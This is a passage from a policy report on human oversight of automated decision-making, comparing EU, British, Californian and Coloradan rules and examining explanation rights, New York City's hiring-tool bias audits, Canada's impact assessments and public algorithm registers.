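For face identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police. A second examiner would catch the first one's careless mistakes. But if the software has found a close lookalike, both may make the same mistake, as the examiner and the witness did in the case of Robert Williams in Detroit.

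Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that they believe the act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias. They found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias. Their main objection is that the act makes the vendor responsible for making overseers aware of the bias, although the bias occurs in the deployer's office. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how long a caseworker has for each file. The act requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but not to deal with automation bias.

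A breach would also be hard to prove, because often nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people use AI, and that both vendors and deployers should be accountable.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that making people aware of over-reliance will do much to reduce it. In one experiment, a short lesson on how AI works did not reduce over-reliance. In a European Commission experiment, professionals were warned that relying on a model could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed a fair model. Article 14 also does not address the risk of relying too little on a system, although most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study would have done better by following the algorithm more closely.

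The act also leaves out much of the software that has done the most harm. Its definition of AI generally excludes programs that only apply rules written by people, so a European system like Australia's Robodebt would probably not need a human overseer under Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI.

Nobody can yet say how Article 14 works in practice. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026, but on 29 June the Council adopted a law delaying them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Under this law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

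The delay was partly because the standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the EU for only giving itself more time.

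### Britain's change of approach

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then largely reversed it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions without a human. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

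The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. In guidance on AI written under the earlier law, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation against other relevant information instead of applying it routinely, and should have the authority and competence to reject it.

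DWP says its advances model involves no automated decision-making. Under this test, that is probably right for refusals, because staff judge flagged requests without seeing the score. The automatic approvals probably are automated decisions, because paying a claimant has a legal effect, though claimants who are paid are unlikely to object. The model also selects requests for checking without human involvement, but the resulting median delay of one day may not be significant enough for the act to apply.

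Under the reform, many decisions involve a human only after they are made, instead of before. A person who doesn't know to ask for a reviewer, or is too ill or busy to ask, may never get one.

### California's three conditions

California's new rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to use it, analyses it alongside any other relevant information, and has the authority to make a different decision based on that analysis.

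The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but not insurance or public benefits. They apply only to businesses above certain limits, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal data on 100,000 consumers or households.

The requirement to analyse other information is the one best supported by the evidence. Access to families' records probably helped staff in Allegheny County when the tool there showed wrong scores. A reviewer who signs denials without opening the file, as Cigna's doctors did, would not meet this requirement. But the requirement doesn't exclude information that depends on the software's output, such as a line-up built around a face match.

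The other two conditions are easier to meet on paper than in practice. People in Green and Chen's experiment understood what a risk score meant but could not tell how well it performed. Reviewers can also have authority in name only, as UnitedHealth's coordinators did if the press reports about their targets are right. Real authority doesn't guarantee good judgment either, as the mid-Atlantic judges' overrides showed.

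California's test therefore shows whether a reviewer had a fair chance to catch mistakes, which is worth requiring, but not whether the reviewer catches any. A business that passes the test is exempt from all the rules, including the duties to give notice and to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, so a business with a poor tool can avoid regulation by adding a reviewer who meets the conditions but still follows the tool.

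### Colorado and tools that only assist

Colorado avoids this problem by also regulating tools that advise people. It passed a broad AI act in 2024 but never applied it, and replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on the same day as California's rules. It applies to organisations of any size and covers software that helps to "make, guide or assist" a decision, including decisions about insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

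The main limit on the law's scope is that the software must "materially influence" the decision, which means its output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must explain the software's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

Colorado's attorney general has been writing rules to explain what "material influence" means. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that an August draft offered a lower and a higher standard. An interim draft of 6 October adopted the standard that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports. But it also presumes that an output materially influenced a decision about a person if the output was about that person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing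 that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on the Chamber's behalf to presuming that a tool influenced a reviewer who reached the same conclusion. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons.

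The Dane County trial gives an idea of how often such a presumption could be wrong, although Colorado's law does not cover bail. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when he saw the printout and 69.9% when he did not. The printout therefore led him to agree in at least 5.6% of cases and at most 30.1%, the share in which he would otherwise have disagreed. Ignoring sampling error, that is between 7% and 40% of the cases in which he saw the printout and agreed. He would have agreed anyway in at least 60% of them.

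The Chamber is therefore right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. The presumption can still be defended as a way of putting the burden of proof on the deployer, which knows what its reviewers saw and did. The person it turned down usually knows neither. The workers Meta dismissed, for example, could not show how it had chosen them. A larger weakness is that the presumption misses influence that doesn't produce agreement. In the Colorado child-protection trial, access to a score changed which families the teams investigated but did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores.

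The Chamber's other proposals have less support from past cases. It wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed cut-offs, arguing that they "exercise no discretion of their own". Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software also had no discretion, which was part of the problem. The Chamber also argues that the draft's human review requirements go beyond the statute, which it says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. Cigna's doctors had medical training and the power to approve claims, so those two requirements alone would not have helped patients.

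Other business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the state's hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company gets 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber expected final rules only shortly before the law takes effect.

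*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier act in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended. It is unclear how far a challenge to the replaced act affects the new one. The attorney general is still writing rules for the new act.

### The same refusal under three laws

Suppose that a lender's software recommends refusing a loan and an officer refuses it. Leaving aside exemptions for particular industries, the likely results are:

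| What the officer does | GDPR after SCHUFA | California | Colorado's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the refusal in two seconds | Automated | Automated | Covered |
| Analyses the file but always follows the score | Probably automated | Probably not automated | Covered |
| Analyses the file and independently agrees | Probably not automated | Not automated | Presumed covered, unless the lender rebuts it |

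The laws differ most in how they treat an officer who reviews a case and then defers to the automated recommendation. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, about 90% of participants went along with a strongly biased recommendation, which suggests that such officers could be common where cases are close. An outside investigator would also find it hard to tell this officer from one who agrees independently, because both leave the same record.

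### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, thinks lawmakers have taken the wrong approach to human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by software. The rest either stress that staff must be free to override the software or require staff involvement to be meaningful.

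Green reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that reviewers cannot reliably do what policies requiring human review expect of them. This makes it worse that an agency can use the promise of human review to justify a tool it should not have adopted. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result.

The second argument fits several cases well. DWP, Workday and SafeRent all answered concerns about discrimination partly by saying that people make the final decision.

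The evidence for the first argument is more mixed, especially since 2022. The Colorado child-protection trial suggests that a score can improve a team's decisions, and in Texas physicians approved more than half of the Medicare requests that had failed the first check. These reviewers had information that the software lacked, or time to discuss the case. Green's claim is stronger for people who have little information beyond what the software uses, as in most online experiments.

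Green would let agencies use algorithms with human review, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves staff's decisions. It could not use the algorithm until the public had been able to examine this justification and a democratic process had approved it.

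*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, including respect for the dignity of the person affected and having someone to hold responsible. A claimant may reasonably want a caseworker to hear their explanation even if this doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. But these reasons don't help an agency that defends its software by saying that staff will correct the mistakes.

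Green's rule is hard to apply in practice because good evidence is expensive and may not give a clear answer. The Dane County trial took years and found no clear benefit, so the county would have had trouble justifying the PSA under it, and had adopted the tool before the final results were in. Many smaller agencies could never run a trial that large, so a strict requirement would effectively bar them from using such tools unless they could rely on evidence from elsewhere.

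Green's proposal also requires evidence to justify using the software, but not to justify leaving decisions to the staff it would assist. Amsterdam nearly followed this procedure with Smart Check, consulting benefit recipients and testing the model before adopting it. When the city dropped the model, the decisions went back to caseworkers, who did not have to pass any test.

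## Notice, explanation and appeal

If a reviewer misses a mistake, the next person who could catch it is the one the decision is about. That person has to learn that the institution used software, find out why the decision went against them, correct any wrong data, and either get someone to decide again or go to court. People drop out at every stage, including many with a good case. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, eventually reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

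### Notice in Colorado and California

Colorado and California will require notices from 1 January 2027. The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* with California's rules as Zweifel-Keegan describes them.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that the deployer uses such software, which can be a prominent public posting | Notice of which data affect the output, how the business uses it, what role a person plays, and how to opt out |
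| After the decision | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a plain description of the decision and the software's role | On request, how the software processed the person's data, what it produced and how the business used it |
| Correction | Wrong facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores | Not in these rules, though state privacy law has a general right to correct data |
| Another decision | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | An opt-out beforehand or a human appeal afterwards, with exceptions |

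A job applicant in Colorado may first see only a general notice on the employer's website, but the employer must write to them after a rejection in which software played a material part. California requires a more detailed first notice, but applicants must then ask for information about their own case. Those who skipped the notice may not know they can ask.

Colorado's act also has large exemptions. Health insurers only have to give patients a general notice that they use such technology for coverage decisions. If an insurer refused a claim the way Cigna did, the patient would therefore probably get no explanation under the act. Other insurers count as compliant if they follow a separate state law on algorithms. The act also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, which may exempt benefit fraud scores like those in Rotterdam and Britain.

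### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

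An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing more. She went to court again, and the Austrian judges asked the EU court what the GDPR required. The EU court answered in February 2025, more than five years after she had first won, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

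The EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. A company must still give an explanation when the calculation is complicated. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, could be enough.

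This standard produces explanations that are easier to understand but harder to check. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose the woman's data, the formula and her value on each factor. To let the woman test whether the agency's account was true, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She can't test the account using only a sentence about how a higher income would have helped.

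Under the EU court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally put trade secrets ahead of the person's access to the information. Colorado lets the organization using the system decide, and it may withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person that it has done so.

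The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions, although after the SCHUFA ruling these can include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person made based on the output of a high-risk system. It lets people ask the deployer for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. But this right depends on the act's high-risk rules, so the delay to those rules probably postpones it until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

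### Two ways to explain a refused loan

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or offer to provide them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Official guidance advises against listing more than four reasons, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to a free copy and a chance to dispute errors.

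An invented example shows how such a list compares with a counterfactual. A lender gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of yearly income and two points for each year in their current job. It subtracts one point for every $200 of credit-card debt and lends to anyone with at least 30 points.

| | Applicant | Applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Would have been enough by itself |
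|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $32,000 | 32 | 38 | $38,000 |
| Time in current job | 1 year | 2 | 14 | 4 years |
| Card debt | $2,000 | −10 | −5 | $800 |
| Total | | 24 | 47 | |

One method that American regulators accept is to compare the applicant with the average on each factor and report the largest shortfalls. If this lender reports two reasons, they will be a short time in the job and a low income. Both are true, but the applicant can't quickly change either. Paying off $1,200 of card debt would have been enough for approval, but the notice would not mention the debt or that the applicant was only six points short.

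A counterfactual gives a clearer target. The lender could truthfully write, "Had your income been $38,000, you would have been approved." But either of two other single changes would also have worked, and the lender chose which one to mention. The statement also holds only if nothing else changes. If the applicant reaches $38,000 by changing employers, the time in the job falls to zero, the total is 28 points, and the lender refuses again. The lender may also have raised its threshold by then.

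Either explanation could leave the applicant unaware of a mistake in the data. Suppose $1,600 of the card debt belongs to someone with a similar name. With the correct debt of $400, the applicant would have had 32 points and received the loan. A list of the facts the lender used would prompt the applicant to check the debt, but the two reasons and the sentence about income would not.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (draft, August 2026) would require deployers to give a refused applicant the main reasons for the decision, any score or inference behind those reasons, and the data that produced it. A deployer that could not explain how its software had influenced a decision would be breaking the law. But the draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason, so the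 applicant might still not learn how much either had mattered.

### Correcting the facts but not the score

Errors in American credit files are common. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 people checked their files with expert help. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty saw a score change by more than 25 points. Most people have no such help, so many of these errors would presumably have stayed in the files.

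There is a practical reason for Colorado to exclude scores and predictions from the information people can correct. An applicant can disprove a debt with a bank statement, but cannot easily use their own file to disprove an estimate that they have a 24% chance of default. The exclusion matters most when a faulty formula is applied to accurate facts.

An example in the August draft shows the limits of the right to correct personal data. A landlord charges a tenant double the usual deposit because the tenant scored 82 out of 100 for risk of property damage, based on rental history and credit score. The tenant could correct a false entry in the rental history, but could not use this right to argue that the formula treats that history too harshly. The credit score is exempt from correction, so the tenant would have to dispute the data behind it with the credit bureau. The act does not expressly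 require the landlord to recalculate the risk score after a correction, so the tenant would also need to ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

The October draft still requires deployers to disclose a person's score on request. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objects that people could use scores to work out a company's formula and commit fraud. That is plausible for someone who can collect many scores, but a single score reveals little about the formula. Without their score, refused applicants can't tell whether they were close to approval or far from it. The Chamber also wants deployers to disclose only the categories of their data sources, such as "public records", instead of naming each source. An applicant with a false court record then wouldn't know which company had supplied it.

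### Asking for a second decision

The act does not define "commercially reasonable", so it is unclear how often Colorado companies will have to offer a human review. When they do, the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. The Chamber's summary of the statute leaves out both conditions.

In California, an appeal must go to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. But a business doesn't have to offer an appeal or an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability in hiring or admissions, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Applicants may therefore have no right to appeal when software screens out their CVs.

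Research on human intervention has often measured whether it makes people feel fairly treated. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied a system Amsterdam proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city used either software alone or software with a person involved. The software either followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and used either public or non-public data.

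Participants thought a person and software together were more capable and better intentioned than software alone. Those who saw the decision-maker as capable and honest tended to see the process as fairer. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect on its own. Participants' agreement with the city's rental policy may also have affected how fair the process seemed, which would make perceived fairness a poor measure of the procedure itself.

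Earlier results were mixed. Two studies that Yurrita and colleagues cite found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and automation with human supervision. A third found a benefit, but for complex tasks only when participants could compare the options side by side. Explanations have more consistently made people feel better informed, which is associated with seeing the process as fair.

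None of these results shows that the decisions became more accurate. Participants in the 2025 experiment judged a description of the procedure, not a reviewer's record, so a reviewer who approved everything might have made the process look just as fair. People may still value being heard for its own sake, but their satisfaction isn't evidence that an institution's appeals catch mistakes.

There is much less direct evidence that appeals improve decisions. Successful appeals help the people who bring them, but may not help anyone else. Australian tribunal members ruled against Robodebt many times while the government kept using the same method. Michigan reversed far more findings by reviewing all the cases without waiting for appeals.

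### Arkansas, Houston and Loomis

Someone whom a company ignores can't sue under Colorado's new act, but they can still use older laws, such as those against discrimination. They can also complain to the attorney general. The attorney general's department received $46,190 for the act's first budget year, on the assumption that it would need less than half of one full-time post. People challenging an American government body can also rely on the Constitution, which requires due process before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. This generally includes notice and a fair chance to respond.

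In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care the state would fund for disabled people, using their own judgment. In 2016 the state began using a formula that sorted people into groups based on an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. The state cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal judge ruled that year that the state's notices did not explain the cuts well enough, but better notices would not have restored anyone's hours.

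In 2018, in a second lawsuit, a state judge struck down the formula because the state had not properly notified the public when adopting it. The ruling did not depend on whether the formula was fair or accurate, and the state introduced a different system the next year. The litigation also revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, affecting hundreds of people. Someone appealing alone would have had little chance of finding that error.

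Houston's school district used software to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. Teachers could not check the calculations because the vendor, SAS, treated its method as a trade secret. The district also told them it could not correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

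In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its method secret, but reasoned that the district might then have to stop using the scores for such serious decisions. The district settled before trial. It agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified, and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs.

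Eric Loomis had less success challenging an automated score. Wisconsin police had linked him to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee from an officer. The judge saw a report in which COMPAS rated him a high risk, then sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the vendor kept COMPAS's weights secret.

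In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but let them consider it for matters such as whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community. It also required reports containing a score to warn judges that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

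Houston's teachers did better than Loomis partly because a human judge had decided his sentence. The teachers could argue that they might lose their jobs over an unverifiable score, while Wisconsin could point to the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis had no way to test that statement. The warnings may not help later defendants much either, since a similar warning seemed to make little difference in the European Commission's experiment.

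## Audits, impact assessments and public registers

Audits, impact assessments and public registers are supposed to let someone examine a whole system and find faults that individual appeals miss, such as the Arkansas software's error in handling cerebral palsy. They differ in who examines the system, how much that person can see, and whether anyone has to act on a bad result.

### New York City's bias audits

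Since July 2023, a New York City law has barred employers from using certain software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial software.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that at least tests for disparate impact. In practice, the test compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case. The employer hires the auditor, who must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, according to the city rules published by American Legal Publishing.

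The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by comparing its selection rate with that of the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of this measure, argues that it can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at one-ninth of the men's rate.

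The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* points out that employers have to offer an alternative assessment only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability, although law firms often describe the notice as offering an opt-out.

The law sets no consequences for a bad result. An employer may keep using a tool that falls below the four-fifths rule's 0.8 threshold, as long as it publishes the figure. The law relies instead on publicity. In theory, applicants will avoid employers with biased tools, and employers who fear discrimination lawsuits will buy fairer ones.

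### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, most of which hire Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

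The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers software only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence. Suppose two employers use the same tool and also consider interviews and experience. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and interviews and experience 30% each. The second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%. Only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself how to describe its process.

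Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tools, or has decided that its tools are exempt. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

The audits that employers did publish look unusually good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

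Employers have a reason to hide bad results, though this doesn't prove that they do. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, although the law doesn't make clear whether each applicant counts as a separate violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio would give the plaintiffs initial evidence.

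Even an honest audit may reveal little about a particular employer. The rules let employers pool their data with that of other companies that use the same tool, and the 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. They omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability among the problems they met when building software to automate these audits.

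### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the task, and had not had many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

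A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when applicants rarely know that software has scored them. Even those who knew could have trouble complaining. When the state comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

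The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could reveal employers that had failed to publish a required one.

The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report. It declined to look for violators without a complaint or to study why complaints were so rare. Although it had done little to look for violations, it cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

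The department has since become more active. Sam Levine, who took over early in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has more staff, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The extra staff will help most if the department has them question employers who say the law doesn't apply to them.

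### Canada's questionnaire

An impact assessment is supposed to find problems before an institution starts using an automated system. Canada has required one since its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. The directive applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as who gets a visa or a benefit. The department answers about 100 questions about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the planned safeguards. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels.

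| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected effects | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | Expert review, but software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | Expert review, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Over 75% | Permanent | As for level III, plus approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

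A bad score therefore leads to stricter conditions, not a ban. The department can also lower its score by 15% by reporting strong safeguards. A system that scored 55% would then drop from level III to level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Because the department fills in the questionnaire itself, it has some influence over which rules it must follow.

Departments must publish their assessments. By spring 2024 they had published 18, while a research group led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario had counted about 300 uses of AI in the federal government. Many of those uses involved no decision about a person, and the directive exempted older systems. As in New York, outsiders couldn't tell how many required assessments were missing. A register that the government opened in November 2025, which lists more than 400 AI systems, should make missing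 assessments easier to spot.

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies and some companies, including lenders that score people's credit, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and to send the results to a regulator. The delay to the act's high-risk rules probably postpones this duty until December 2027.

### What the registers leave out

People can at least learn from a register that a system exists. Britain's central government departments have had to publish records of their significant algorithmic tools since 2024, but only 33 records were public by January 2025, and the total has since reached 125. Departments write the records themselves and can withhold details, as the Department for Work and Pensions did with the scale of its advances model.

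The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and had more than 1,000 entries by the end of 2025. It includes simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and listing a system has been largely voluntary. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, asked 70 public organisations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. Only about 5% of the systems were in the register.

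American federal agencies list thousands of uses of AI, but they decide for themselves what to report. When the Government Accountability Office checked an earlier round of these lists in 2023, it found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of 20 agencies. In April 2025, the White House budget office set stricter rules for uses that agencies classify as high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who oversee it, and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless the agency's own chief AI officer granted a waiver.

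A use counts as high-impact if the software's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. This leaves much the same loophole as New York's weighting test, because an agency that describes a score as one factor among several may conclude that the rules don't apply.

New York City's government has similar trouble keeping track of its software. Its annual report in March 2026 listed a record number of tools, but a follow-up by the state comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report what they used. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate agencies' tools and take complaints from the public, was due by June. By August the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

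### What outsiders found, and with what access

An auditor's access limits what an audit can find. New York's rules leave that access largely up to the auditor, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). But *Null Compliance* notes that in practice, employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings.

| Access | Example | What it revealed | What it could not show |
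|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting invented cases | Name-swap tests of language models | Whether a name changes the result | How employers use the result |
| Scores and later outcomes | ProPublica's study of COMPAS | Different error rates by race | How the formula worked |
| The model and much of its training data | Lighthouse Reports in Rotterdam | The effect of each input | Whether gaps in scores matched real differences |
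| Internal records of staff's work | ProPublica's report on Cigna | An average of 1.2 seconds per denial | How many denials were wrong |

Access to data is sometimes more useful than access to source code. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' medical records to find the bias in the American health-care score.

Public bodies with legal powers can demand documents that journalists have to request or obtain from a source. The Dutch data protection authority used its powers to find out how the tax authority had handled nationality data. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements, such as protection against bias or unauthorised access. Australia's Royal Commission obtained the documents that supported the second Robodebt settlement.

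Internal reviews often found the problem before outsiders did, as with Robodebt, Rotterdam's model and DWP's advances model. In these cases, outsiders contributed mainly by making the fault public, so that the institution had to answer for it. Amsterdam was an exception, because the city published its own unfavourable results and ended the project.

### Auditing the model or the institution

Critics object that auditors can approve a model without examining the institution that uses it. Much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair came from demands for full repayment over small mistakes, which no test of the risk score would have revealed. An impact ratio for Cigna's software would not have shown that doctors were signing denials without reading them. New York's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

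*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) supplements the statistical test that New York requires with a review of how the organisation governs the tool and an assessment of its risks. This would be an improvement, but good written policies do not guarantee good practice. Detroit's policy of treating face matches only as tips, for example, did not prevent Porcha Woodruff's arrest. To check practice, an auditor would have to examine a sample of real cases, including how long staff spent on them and what they read, and few current rules require this.

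Defenders of audits reply that even a narrow audit leaves a record others can use. New York offers some support for this. The comptroller could find 17 potential violations only because companies had posted their audits. Someone had also archived the report that one employer took down, so researchers still have it. DWP's published record of its advances model is thin, but it lets outsiders compare the department's claims with how the system works.

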